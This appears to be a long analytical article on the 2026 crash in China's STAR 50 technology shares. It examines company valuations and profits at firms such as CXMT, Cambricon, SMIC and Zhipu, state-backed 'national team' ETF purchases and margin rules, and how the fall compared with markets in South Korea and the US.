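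At the June peak the index's companies were worth about 8.2 trillion yuan, judging by the Reuters figures, so a price-to-earnings ratio of 250 implies trailing profits of about 33 billion yuan. By late October all of the companies had reported second-quarter results, and some had also reported third-quarter results. Replacing one old quarter with a new one would have raised trailing profits to about 43 billion yuan, and replacing two would have raised them to about 53 billion. Trailing profits therefore probably rose by between 30% and 60%, so the 50% rise that the ratios imply is plausible.

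Forecasts seem to have risen too. The forward ratio roughly halved between the peak and mid-October, while the index fell by almost 40%, which implies that expected profits grew by about a fifth. Some of that growth came from moving the forecast period forward by three and a half months. But these figures show no sign that falling profits caused the crash. Investors paid less for each yuan of profit, as the fund managers in 东方财富网's *3个月回撤超两成！科创50指数跌至近半年低位，“估值杀”成主因* (2026) also concluded.

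The shares were still expensive in late October. The companies were worth about 4.8 trillion yuan and would have needed yearly profits of 160 billion yuan to bring their price-to-earnings ratio down to 30. At the pace of the first nine months, they were earning about 72 billion a year, so profits would have had to rise to 2.2 times that level. At the June peak in share prices, they would have needed 272 billion, almost four times that level.

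Investors didn't have all of these results in October. By the 27th, the day after Reuters published its analysis, only 14 members of the STAR 50 had reported, and their profits were up 46%, according to 每日经济新闻's *186家科创板公司三季报披露 合计营收超4266亿元* (2026). The whole index's much higher growth became clear only in November.

### How much of the growth came from CXMT?

The totals for the whole STAR Market look even better, but they depend heavily on CXMT. The 614 companies that had reported by early November earned 223.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, almost six times as much as a year before. CXMT had told investors to expect a profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan, according to 证券时报's *66家科创板公司前三季度合计净利实现翻倍增长* (2026), so it earned nearly 60% of the total. Without CXMT, profits roughly doubled, and only about half of the 614 companies increased their profits.

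CXMT can't have been among the STAR 50 companies in 毛's figures, because it earned almost three times as much as all of them together. At its first-day closing value of 3.28 trillion yuan, it would trade at about 19 times its yearly profit if it kept earning at the pace of the first nine months. When CXMT joins the STAR 50, the index's price-to-earnings ratio could therefore drop considerably even if no share price fell.

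Official statistics reported by Liu also show strong growth, with profits at high-tech manufacturers rising 50.9% in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 16% for all large industrial companies. High-tech manufacturing includes drugs and aircraft as well as electronics, and many of the companies aren't listed, so the figure doesn't measure profits from AI. High memory prices may explain some of the rise, since CXMT alone went from a loss of 5.3 billion yuan to a profit of over 130 billion.

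### Cambricon and SMIC

The table shows the latest results for some of the best-known companies. "Adjusted" profit leaves out items that a company or its regulator treats as one-off or unrelated to normal business.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Growth in revenue | Net profit | Adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | January–September | 9.5 billion yuan | 107% | 3.7 billion yuan | 3.5 billion yuan |
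| SMIC | January–September | 60.6 billion yuan | 22% | 7.3 billion yuan | 5.6 billion yuan |
| Moore Threads | January–September | 3.3 billion yuan | 319% | 38 million yuan | −131 million yuan |
| MetaX | January–September | 2.8 billion yuan | 128% | 639 million yuan | 259 million yuan |
| Zhipu | January–June | 954 million yuan | 400% | −2.07 billion yuan | −1.96 billion yuan |
| MiniMax | January–June | $117 million | 283% | −$358 million | −$293 million |

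Cambricon is the most profitable of the AI chip designers in the table. Its shares closed at 968 yuan on 26 October, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), Cambricon's own filing, lists 628 million shares, so the company was worth about 608 billion yuan. That was about 146 times its profit over the previous twelve months, even though the shares had fallen by more than a third since June.

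Cambricon aims for total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan from 2026 to 2028 (郑, 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*). Meeting that target would do much to justify this price. If its fourth quarter matches its third, revenue for 2026 will be about 13 billion yuan, which leaves 87 billion for the next two years. Revenue would then have to grow by about 113% in each of those years, reaching 59 billion yuan in 2028. At its recent profit margin of 39%, Cambricon would earn 23 billion yuan in 2028, and the October share price would value the company at 26 times that profit.

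So a buyer in October didn't need to expect Cambricon to do better than its own target. But to meet that target, the company would have to grow slightly faster than in 2026 for two more years, starting from a much higher level. Cambricon is preparing for large sales. Its inventories grew by 41% in the third quarter to 11.7 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the first nine months. If demand is lower than expected or chip prices fall, those inventories will lose value.

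SMIC's price is harder to justify with growth. On 12 November the company was worth 956.6 billion yuan, or about $143 billion, at its mainland share price, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). The broker Caitong Securities expects SMIC to earn $1.4 billion in 2026 and $2.5 billion in 2028, so the shares cost about 100 times expected 2026 earnings and 58 times expected 2028 earnings. To bring the 2028 ratio down to 30 at the same share price, SMIC would have to earn nearly twice Caitong's optimistic forecast for that year.

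SMIC can't raise its output quickly because its factories are nearly full. They ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Full factories helped lift its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 22% to 29.9% in a year. To grow much further, SMIC has to build more factories, which takes years and adds to its costs. It expects its gross margin to fall to between 26% and 28% in the fourth quarter.

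### First profits at Moore Threads and MetaX

Moore Threads made a small profit in the first nine months of 2026, although it had forecast in its prospectus that it would break even in 2027 at the earliest. Excluding one-off items, it lost 131 million yuan over the nine months but made 20 million in the third quarter, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). Revenue in that quarter was almost 19 times as high as a year earlier.

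Profits this small are a poor guide to whether the share price is reasonable, because a few million yuan more or less would greatly change Moore Threads' price-to-earnings ratio. Investors have to guess how large the company will eventually become and what margin it will earn. 卜 calculates in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that its gross margin fell from 62% to 54% in a year. This could be an early sign of price competition, but a change in product mix or higher supply costs could also explain it, and the company doesn't give margins for each product.

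MetaX reported a much larger profit than Moore Threads, but 59% of it came from one-off items, mostly gains on financial assets. 凤凰网's *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026) calculates that these assets gained 926 million yuan in the first half of the year and lost 383 million in the third quarter. MetaX had been investing in other companies in its supply chain, so its reported profit was highest while prices in the sector were rising, then dropped to 27 million yuan in the third quarter. Its chip business improved over the same period, from a loss of 49 million yuan in the first half to a profit of 308 million in the third quarter, excluding one-off items.

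The same thing happened on a larger scale at SMIC. Its operating profit rose by a third between the second and third quarters, but its net profit fell by 10.6%, mainly because investment funds in which it owns stakes had lost value. A crash in share prices can thus reduce the reported profits of a company that owns other companies' shares, making its business look weaker than it is. A boom can raise those profits and make the company's own shares look cheaper than they are.

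Both chip designers are also spending far more cash than they take in. Moore Threads' operations used 3.3 billion yuan in nine months, slightly more than its total revenue, and MetaX's used 1.3 billion. Much of the money went on inventories and advance payments to suppliers. Such spending is normal for a company whose sales are multiplying, but both depend on the cash they have raised from investors until customers' payments cover their spending.

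### Can developers make money from open-weight models?

Zhipu and MiniMax are further from making a profit. Zhipu's net loss narrowed by 12% in the first half of 2026, but its adjusted loss widened by 12%, and it spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue. Its gross margin was 26.4%, so it would need half-yearly revenue of about 8 billion yuan, more than eight times what it had, to cover that spending alone. At the 50% margin it had a year earlier, it would need 4.3 billion yuan.

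In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, it earned 86.5% by running models itself and charging for use, according to 魏 (2026), in *透视大模型双雄中报：盈利拐点尚远*. Customers pay for each token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, points out in the article that every token uses computing power and electricity. A model developer's costs therefore rise with use, whereas an app developer can serve another million users at almost no cost.

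Open-weight models make it even harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose a developer spends 1 billion yuan to train a model, and running it costs 2 yuan per million tokens. If only the developer can sell access, it might charge 10 yuan per million tokens and recover its training costs after selling 125 trillion tokens. If the model is open, any cloud company with enough chips can run it without having paid for the training. Competition might then push the price down to 2.20 yuan, and the developer would have to sell 5,000 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. The doubts about open-weight models that Schwartz quotes from the Financial Times are based on this reasoning.

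In practice a developer has some protection from rivals. Rivals need spare chips, customers may prefer the company that knows the model best, and the developer can keep its newest model private for a while. Zhipu reported that both usage and prices had risen on its platform, according to 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). Its overall gross margin fell because it moved from installing models to running them, which is less profitable. But the margin on running models rose from negative to positive, according to 杨's *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%* (2026). The fall in Zhipu's overall margin is therefore poor evidence of a price war.

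MiniMax's figures fit the price-war argument better. Its gross margin fell from 33.7% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, but revenue grew much less. Annualised recurring revenue, the yearly sum MiniMax would earn at its current pace, was just over $800 million in August, according to 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). That was about five times its average pace in the first quarter. Revenue per token probably fell a lot, although free use or a shift to cheaper models could have contributed as well as price cuts.

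Even $800 million a year in revenue would not cover MiniMax's costs at its current margin. It would leave about $143 million after the cost of running the models, while the company's other adjusted costs ran at about $630 million a year in the first half.

### The precedents of solar panels and electric cars

Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, told Reuters that chipmakers and AI suppliers would end up in a price war "just like all other Chinese manufacturers". Solar panels are the clearest precedent. Local governments and state-backed investors helped many companies build factories for nearly identical products. The International Energy Agency expected the world's factories, most of them in China, to be able to make over 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year by the end of 2024, more than twice what customers would buy. Longi, one of the largest panel makers, went from a profit of 10.8 billion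 yuan in 2023 to a loss of 8.6 billion in 2024.

Solar power shows that a technology can spread quickly while the companies that make it lose money. China installed about 277 gigawatts of it in 2024, 28% more than the year before.

Electric cars followed a milder version of this pattern. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands of electric and hybrid cars in China in 2024 and expected only 15 of them to be financially viable by 2030. BYD, the largest maker, cut prices by up to 34% in May 2025, and its net profit for that quarter fell by about 30%. But BYD remained profitable, so a price war doesn't have to ruin the strongest companies.

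Price wars can last a long time when companies have already paid for their factories. SMIC's production costs were $2.24 billion in the third quarter, but $946 million of that was depreciation and amortisation, which mostly spread the cost of existing factories and machines over several years. SMIC could cut its prices by about 60% and still cover its other production costs. If there were too many chip factories, each owner would have a reason to keep producing even at prices too low to ever pay for a new one. Local governments that want to save jobs can also keep weak companies in business.

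AI chip designers don't own factories, but they have already paid for their research. Moore Threads has a gross margin of 54%, so it could halve its prices and still make a little on each sale, but it would have almost nothing left to develop its next chip.

### Why AI chips may be different

China had a shortage of chips in autumn 2026. CXMT told investors that demand for its memory chips still exceeded supply. 金融界's *国产芯片越来越强，科创50现在的估值怎么看？* (2026) reports that Chinese makers of AI chips were raising their prices in October. The article promotes a fund that tracks the STAR 50, so its author had a reason to stress good news. But customs data in another fund promotion, 金融界's *科技板块估值调整，不妨一起看看这几件事* (2026), show that China's chip exports nearly doubled in the first nine months of the year.

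New factories could reduce chipmakers' profits, as they did for solar panel makers. Hua Hong and its partners are investing $4.17 billion in a production line that will process about 55,000 silicon wafers a month. If many other companies do the same and demand slows, today's shortage could turn into overcapacity.

US export controls give Chinese chipmakers some protection by limiting which foreign AI chips Chinese customers can buy. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who believe Chinese customers will keep switching to Chinese chips even if the US relaxes its controls. SMIC earned 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue in China and said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than it expected. But many of its chips aren't for AI, so most of that revenue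 isn't evidence of demand for AI.

Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Huawei can still undercut each other, even if they are protected from Nvidia. The solar price war was also mainly among Chinese companies. Export controls make it harder for Chinese factories to buy the best equipment. That may keep AI chips scarce and expensive, but it also limits how many Cambricon can get made, and it needs to sell a great many to meet its revenue target.

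Low prices for AI models could help chipmakers, because cheaper models attract more use and more use requires more chips. Low prices are less favourable for the developers. Suppose a developer charges 10 yuan for a service that costs 6 yuan to provide. If it cuts the price to 7 yuan, its profit on each sale drops from 4 yuan to 1, and it has to sell four times as much to earn the same gross profit. Its revenue would then be 2.8 times as high, so revenue can grow very fast while profit doesn't grow at all.

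A price war among chipmakers would hurt their profits just as much. If Cambricon met its revenue target but competition halved its profit margin, it would earn about 11.5 billion yuan in 2028 instead of 23 billion. At its late-October share price, the company would then be valued at 53 times that year's profit, almost twice the Nasdaq 100's ratio.

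## How did the authorities try to steady prices, and did it work?

State-backed investors appear to have sold heavily in January 2026 to slow the rally, and from July they bought shares to slow the fall. Some of these steps moved prices sharply within a day or two. But the STAR 50 rose about 75% between April and June, then lost almost half its value.

Beijing wanted a steadily rising "slow bull" market. In January the state broadcaster CCTV called for a "long-term bull" instead of a "crazy bull", according to Nikkei Asia. Beijing wanted steady gains partly because many Chinese households keep most of their savings in property. Axios' *Why China's "national team" buys up stocks* reports that house prices, adjusted for inflation, have fallen back to their 2006 level. Trivium China's *The national team emerges to support A-shares* (2026) describes the slow bull policy as a mix of stricter market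 discipline, higher dividends and a bigger role for institutional investors, with few direct rescues.

### Who belongs to the national team?

The "national team" is a nickname for the state-backed investors that buy or sell shares to steady the market. It has no official list of members, but Reuters' *What is China's 'national team'* (2026) names Central Huijin as the main one. Huijin is the domestic arm of China Investment Corporation, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and owns stakes in the biggest Chinese banks, brokers and insurers. Other members include China Securities Finance, the state holding companies China Reform and China Chengtong, and investment vehicles of the foreign exchange regulator.

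The team holds about 6% of all A-shares by value, according to estimates cited by investingLive. It is unclear how much more it could buy. China Investment Corporation reported assets of over $1.57 trillion for 2024, but these include shares and bonds around the world, and only about 1% was cash.

Some of the money comes from the central bank through "relending". It lends cheaply to commercial banks, which lend the money to companies that want to buy back their own shares or to large shareholders that want to buy more. China Reform and Chengtong can also use these loans. By the end of October, applications had reached about 440 billion yuan, according to 央广网's *事关稳市场稳预期！中国证监会四问四答* (2026). A second scheme, the swap facility, lets brokers, fund managers and insurers raise money for buying shares by putting up part of their portfolios as collateral. They had used it for 105 billion yuan.

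### How does buying an ETF lift share prices?

The national team mostly buys ETFs, funds that hold a basket of shares and trade on the exchange. Suppose it buys so many units of a STAR 50 fund that their price rises to 1.02 yuan, while the shares behind each unit are worth 1 yuan. A broker can then buy the shares, exchange them with the fund for new units and sell those for a profit of almost 2%. The state's purchase of the fund thus leads brokers to buy shares in all 50 companies, in proportion to their weights in the index. This lets the state support a whole index within minutes without picking companies.

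Net subscriptions are the value of the units a fund issues minus the value of those investors return. They are the most common evidence of state buying, but they include private investors' money too. They also leave out any existing units the national team buys from private sellers, because the fund issues no new ones in those trades.

### Selling and stricter rules in early 2026

Nearly $110 billion left Chinese ETFs in the second half of January, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited in investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Analysts thought the outflows were consistent with sales by the national team. The stock exchanges also raised the minimum margin for buying shares with borrowed money from 80% to 100% that month.

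每日经济新闻 reported that regulators also tightened supervision of programme trading, in which computers place orders. This is probably part of the crackdown on high-frequency trading that Reuters mentioned in October. Neither report gives the new limits, so it's impossible to separate their effect from that of the other measures.

The STAR 50 lost about 6% in the first quarter, so these steps may have held it back for a while, but they didn't prevent the steep rally that followed.

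One possible reason is that the national team sold the wrong funds for this purpose. Nikkei Asia reports that an ETF tracking the CSI 300 had record outflows in January. That index includes banks and liquor makers as well as chip companies, so selling the fund pushes all their shares down. Over the first half of the year, the median mainland share fell while chip shares rose sharply. The sales may have widened that gap, though weak household spending also hurt consumer companies.

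### The purchases of July

The STAR 50 fell about 17% in the week to 17 July, as investors cut their borrowing at the fastest pace since the crash of 2015–16, according to The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026). This makes it more likely that borrowing worsened the July losses, but it doesn't show how many investors sold because their brokers forced them to and how many chose to repay their loans.

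China Reform announced on Sunday 19 July that it had spent its own funds and over 50 billion yuan of relending money on shares. *China's 'national team' injects 60 billion yuan to support A-shares* (Chi and Ma, 2026) reports that Chengtong had bought nearly 10 billion yuan of shares and ETFs. Caixin's *China Deploys 'National Team' in Multi-Pronged Stock Market Rescue* (2026) also puts the total at about 60 billion, although Trivium China puts Chengtong's purchases at 20 billion. The two companies had spent 180 billion in April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs. Trivium China took the smaller sum in 2026 as a sign that Beijing wanted to calm investors, not push prices back up, and told readers not to expect a rebound.

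More support came the next day. The CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, met investors in Beijing and promised to do his best to prevent market risks. At least five large insurers pledged to invest more, and one of them, China Life, said it had already bought over 10 billion yuan of shares and funds. The broker GF Securities made another 90 billion yuan available for loans to buy shares, while investors were paying back existing ones. The largest STAR 50 ETF took in a record 13.8 billion yuan in one day.

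The STAR 50 rose only 0.2% that Monday but 11% on Tuesday. Zhuang Jiapeng, a fund manager in Shenzhen, told Bloomberg that investors had seen the ETF purchases as "an official vote of confidence". This supports the idea that investors treat state money as a sign of official approval, at least when the state buys an index fund during a crash. It is weaker evidence about whether they saw Beijing's industrial policy the same way during the boom.

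### Record purchases in October and November

Stock ETFs took in a net 789 billion yuan between the start of October and 2 December, according to 证券时报. Roughly the same amount had left Chinese ETFs in two weeks of January.

Much of this money probably came from the state. According to the broker China Securities, 21 ETFs in which state investors had large holdings took in 671 billion yuan from the start of October to 27 November. Most of November's inflow came on days when the market fell, which also suggests state buying. 财联社 reported that 12 ETFs favoured by Huijin took in 219 billion yuan on the nine days that month when the Shanghai Composite fell. That was about 80% of the inflow to all 21 funds on those days, so the 21 must have taken in about 276 billion yuan, or two-thirds of their total for the month up to the 27th. Private investors can also buy when prices fall, but they had mostly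 been selling in the preceding weeks.

| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | 600–700 billion yuan | State purchases of broad ETFs since July |
| Morgan Stanley | over $100 billion (about 670 billion yuan) | State purchases of A-shares since mid-October |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | about $64 billion (about 430 billion yuan) | State purchases of ETFs in November |

The Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, which comes from 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 中 '국가대표팀' 11월 ETF 역대 최대 640억달러 매수*, is very close to the 420 billion yuan that the 21 funds took in by 27 November. If Bloomberg counted all the money flowing into such funds as state money, its estimate includes some private purchases.

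Morgan Stanley thought the national team still held $150 billion that it had withdrawn from the market. By late November, the 21 funds still had net outflows for the year.

The state was also now supporting technology shares in particular, as well as the market as a whole. UBS estimates that 67% of the national team's net ETF purchases in 2024 and 2025 went into CSI 300 funds. In the recent purchases, about 35% went into funds that track ChiNext and the STAR 50.

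On 2 November the central bank also cut the relending rate to 1%, made the scheme permanent and announced a third round of the swap facility, with 31 firms having applied for over 100 billion yuan. The CSRC planned to let companies listed for less than six months buy back shares to support the price, and to allow such buybacks when a share fell below its offer price. On 6 November the State Council called for better ways to steady the market in one sentence of a long statement on the economy, reprinted in 界面新闻's *国常会：完善资本市场稳市机制* (2026).

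Prices kept falling despite these measures. On 20 November a record 90 billion yuan flowed into ETFs that the national team often trades, according to 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 中 '국가대표팀' ETF에 사상 최대 900억위안 투입*. Four trading days later the STAR 50 was 47% below its peak.

### The cut in margin requirements

On Sunday 22 November the exchanges announced that they would lower the minimum margin for loans to buy shares from 100% to 80%, starting on 30 November. They had raised it from 80% in January, according to 第一财经's *沪深北交易所降低融资保证金比例下限至80%* (2026), so the cut only undid that increase. They had previously cut it in August 2023, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Stock Exchanges Cut Margin Requirements Again to Boost Sluggish Market* (2026).

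An investor can borrow at most the value of the collateral divided by the margin requirement. With 100,000 yuan of collateral, the limit is 100,000 yuan when the requirement is 100% and 125,000 yuan, or 25% more, when it is 80%. Global Times' *China cuts margin requirements for A shares* (2026) gives the same calculation for 1 million yuan.

The new rule can raise demand for shares now, but the bigger loan makes forced selling more likely if prices fall again. If the investor spends both the loan and the original 100,000 yuan on shares, and the broker can sell the shares once they are worth less than 130% of the loan, a 28% fall is now enough to reach that point, down from 35%.

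Xinhua's *China announces measures to steady stock market* (2026) says the cut in the margin requirement could "theoretically" bring in nearly 400 billion yuan. About 300 billion would come from applying it to existing loans and 100 billion from new ones, according to 上海证券报's *融资保证金比例降至80%今起施行 新老合约同步适用* (2026). But investors would have to want to borrow more, and they had been borrowing less. By 26 November, margin debt had fallen by about 900 billion yuan, or 29.6%, from its peak for the year to 2.13 trillion.

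Borrowers' collateral was worth 241% of their debt on average. An investor who borrowed as much as possible at a margin of 100% and put all the money into shares would start with collateral worth 200% of the debt. So the old limit probably didn't stop most borrowers from buying more. Some were closer to it than the average suggests, because brokers count many shares at less than their full value and require more margin for risky ones.

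### The statement of 27 November

The State Council discussed the stock market again on Friday 27 November. Its statement called for the "national team" to do more to steady the market and for Huijin to provide "sufficient liquidity", meaning enough money to keep trading orderly. This was the first statement from such a meeting to use the nickname "national team", and it gave no amount and did not explain what would change.

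每日经济新闻 published the text at 12:47, during the midday trading break. These statements usually come out after the market closes. Yang Delong, an economist at First Seafront Fund, told Liu that the timing reflected a wish to support the market.

The statement came out during a short break in trading, and prices jumped as soon as trading resumed. Most of the STAR 50's gain that day came after the break, and it's hard to credit anything else for the afternoon's rise. This is the clearest evidence that an official measure moved share prices. The statement didn't promise a specific sum, so investors were reacting to what they thought the state would do next.

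Net ETF subscriptions since the start of October fell from about 817 billion yuan on 27 November to 789 billion on 2 December, a net withdrawal of around 28 billion. The sellers may have been private investors taking profits, or the national team may have sold some of its holdings while prices were high.

### What did prices do afterwards?

The table compares prices after four official steps. The January measures don't appear in it because they took effect over several weeks.

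| Step | First days of trading | About a week later | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July: purchases of 60 billion yuan disclosed | STAR 50 up 0.2%, then 11% | Chip shares unsteady | STAR 50 down 22% after three months |
| 2 November: cheaper relending, new swap round | Jump on 4 November | CSI 300 up for the week | CSI 300 down about 2% by 26 November |
| 22 November: margin cut announced | Indexes near their lows on 26 November | Surge after the State Council statement | Too early to tell |
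| 27 November: State Council statement | STAR 50 up 15% that day | STAR 50 about 1% higher than at that day's close, ChiNext 4% lower | Too early to tell |

The effects of the July and early November measures didn't last. Some of the gains of 27 November remained a week later, when the STAR 50 was still 16% above its level of 26 November. On 4 December the Shanghai Composite fell 1.2% and Innolight fell 9%, and the Thai news agency InfoQuest attributed the losses partly to fading government support. But shares in Seoul fell more than 5% the same day, so the bad news wasn't limited to China.

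The July purchases may have helped the wider market more than technology shares. Three months later, the Shanghai Composite was about 1% below its level before the announcement, while the STAR 50 was down 22%. The most heavily traded STAR 50 fund received more money than its CSI 300 counterpart on 20 July, so a lack of state support doesn't explain the difference. The STAR 50's price-earnings ratio was much higher, so it had further to fall.

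Stock ETFs took in 391 billion yuan in October, yet the CSI 300 had its worst month in over ten years. This doesn't prove that the purchases failed, because the national team buys most when prices are falling, and prices might have fallen further without its money. 每日经济新闻 reports that bursts of ETF trading turned the main indexes upward several times during days of losses.

Margin debt fell by about 900 billion yuan, more than all net ETF subscriptions since October. This suggests that state money mostly replaced borrowed money that was leaving the market, although the two figures cover different periods and borrowers can repay loans without selling shares.

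The case that the measures worked is stronger if the aim was to slow the fall. The STAR 50 lost 17% in one week in July, then another 32% over more than four months, to 26 November. State purchases may have helped, but selling often slows anyway once the investors with the largest debts have left the market.

### Should the state have intervened?

The best argument for buying shares in a crash is that a large buyer can stop a chain of forced sales before it pushes prices well below what companies are worth. Duncan Wrigley, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese policymakers now try to slow declines and prevent such spirals, rather than bluntly stop shares from falling.

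This argument was much stronger in July, when borrowing was falling at its fastest rate in a decade, than in late November, when the average borrower's collateral would have had to lose almost half its value to fall to 130% of the loan. People who had borrowed to buy only technology shares were in more danger, but most of the state's money went into broader funds.

Purchases can also keep prices too high. Wang Zhuo, a Shanghai fund manager, said in July that "the only real solution" was for the market to return to more reasonable valuations. On valuation grounds, buying ChiNext funds was easier to defend than buying STAR 50 funds. By 27 November ChiNext's price-earnings ratio had fallen to 25, below the Nasdaq's 28, according to 每日经济新闻. The STAR 50's ratio was 53, even excluding its loss-making companies.

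Repeated rescues may also encourage investors to take more risk. If they expect the state to buy whenever prices fall far enough, they have less reason to worry about paying too much. The November statement could strengthen that expectation. Xi Junyang, a finance professor in Shanghai, told Liu that it made the support look permanent. In Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* (2026), Tao Chuan, chief economist at Guolian Minsheng Securities, said the national team should limit excessive swings without stopping prices from reflecting changing conditions. While prices are falling, it is hard to tell an excessive swing from a response to changing conditions.

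The authorities went much further in 2015. The Shanghai Composite fell from 5,178 on 12 June to 3,629 on 3 July, according to ChinaFile's *How Beijing Intervened to Save China’s Stocks* (2015). On 4 July, the CSRC summoned the heads of 21 brokers to Beijing. The brokers promised to buy at least 120 billion yuan of ETFs, and regulators stopped new listings and barred large shareholders from selling for six months. The index still fell below 3,000 in late August.

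Nikkei Asia writes that regulators had helped cause that crash by cracking down on share loans after prices had soared. In 2026 they tightened the rules in January, before the steepest part of the rally, and loosened them after the fall. They also let new companies list while the national team was buying. CXMT began trading eight days after the July purchases became public, even though investors had been selling other chip shares to make room for it.

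## Did the fall spread to AI markets elsewhere?

AI shares in other countries also fell in autumn 2026, but American technology shares were still setting records three months after the STAR 50 peaked. In The Week, Schwartz asks whether China's crash will affect AI markets in the rest of the world. China's government worried about the effect of foreign markets on China's. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that on 27 November the State Council called for a stronger capacity to respond to "external risks". It also reports that swings in foreign technology shares had hurt Chinese ones.

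It is also possible that each market fell for its own reasons. The three explanations predict different dates:

| Explanation | What the dates should show |
|---|---|
| China's fall pulled other markets down | Other markets fall soon after China, following bad news from China |
| A worldwide retreat from AI shares pulled China down | Other markets fall first or at the same time, and Chinese exporters lose the most |
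| Each market fell for its own reasons | Falls begin at different times, follow local news and sometimes coincide with rises elsewhere |

Trading in Shanghai ends several hours before it begins in New York, so American investors can react to a fall in China on the same date, while Chinese investors can't react to a fall in New York until the next day.

### When did the other markets fall?

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all shares on the American Nasdaq exchange, closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. That was 14 weeks after the STAR 50's peak. ChiNext had already lost 28% by late September, so American investors kept buying American shares despite a severe fall in Chinese technology shares.

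South Korea's market looks much more like China's. The Kospi ended 2025 at about 4,214 and gained 101.1% in the first half of 2026, reaching around 8,475. On 3 December it closed at 5,518.27 (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*), and the next day it fell 5%.

| Index | Earlier level | 4 December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 50 | 2,207.86 (30 June, peak) | about 1,361 | −38% |
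| ChiNext | 4,342.71 (30 June) | about 2,354 | −46% |
| Kospi | about 8,475 (30 June) | about 5,240 | −38% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,599.79 (6 October, peak) | 24,186.78 | −12% |

South Korean shares lost about as much as the STAR 50 over the same five months. The Reuters analysis compared the STAR 50's fall only with the Nasdaq's, which made China's fall look more unusual than it was. It also attributed the crash to a rally that had gone further in China than elsewhere in Asia, but the Kospi had risen much more than the STAR 50 in the first half of 2026.

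Much of the Korean fall seems to have come before the American sell-off of early November. The Kospi had been below 5,500 for about a month before 3 December, so it was probably below that level after losing almost 9% on 6 November. It would then have been at about 6,000 or lower the day before, already 29% below its level at the end of June. It had also fallen on 4 and 5 November, but it would have had to lose about 16% on each of those days to account for the whole drop since June.

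Chip shares in both China and South Korea soared in the spring and lost a large part of their gains by autumn, even though South Korea had no AI Plus plan and no STAR Market. This makes it less clear that China's crash was a local event. Investors could have begun to retreat from Asian chip shares in the summer without a visible effect on the Nasdaq, which also contains many software and internet companies. The losses could also have spread from Shanghai to Seoul. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the two markets day by day from July to September.

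Japan's main index, the Nikkei, was still up more than 20% for the year on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Hong Kong's market had already fallen in the first half of the year, when chip shares were booming elsewhere.

### Opposite directions on 27 October

On 27 October, the day after Reuters published its analysis, the Shanghai Composite fell 1.33% and ChiNext 3.41%. The Kospi rose 3.1% and the Nikkei 1.7%, helped by chipmakers and renewed optimism about AI, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Slides 1.3% as China Tech Sell-Off Deepens* (2026). If China's losses had been spreading, Korean shares should have fallen after a headline about a burst bubble.

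The contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks from the closing figures, because most of the Chinese losses came late in the day. At the midday break the Shanghai Composite was down only about 0.1%. Seoul and Tokyo stop trading at 2.30 p.m. Beijing time, half an hour before Shanghai, so investors there had little time to react to the slide. But Chinese chip shares had already fallen 2.2% by midday, to their lowest level in six months, and investors in Seoul still bought chip shares.

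The late slide also seems to have had a cause within China. According to International Business Times, Bloomberg saw it as a sign of how much the market relied on the national team's support.

### The sell-off after the US elections

The worst days of the autumn for AI shares outside China began in the United States. Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships in the early November elections, and investors feared the party would slow data centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the new capacity expected in 2028, according to The Straits Times.

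On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, losing $2.5 trillion in value, five times what the STAR 50 had lost in nearly four months. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies traded in the US, fell 12%.

The selling reached Asia the next morning. The Kospi fell more than 8%, triggering a 20-minute trading halt, according to AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026). trend.at's *Leitbörsen in Asien stark im Minus* (2026) puts the Korean loss at almost 9% and describes it as part of a sell-off that had spread from the US. Taiwan's index fell more than 8% and the Nikkei roughly 6%, according to Sinkewicz's *Asian stock markets plunge* (2026).

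Chinese shares fell much less. The Shanghai Composite lost 1.1%, and in Hong Kong the Hang Seng index fell 1% and an index of AI shares fell 4%, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026). The STAR 50 is a better comparison with the Kospi than the Shanghai Composite, which contains many banks and energy companies. The STAR 50 fell as much as 5% before recovering some of the loss.

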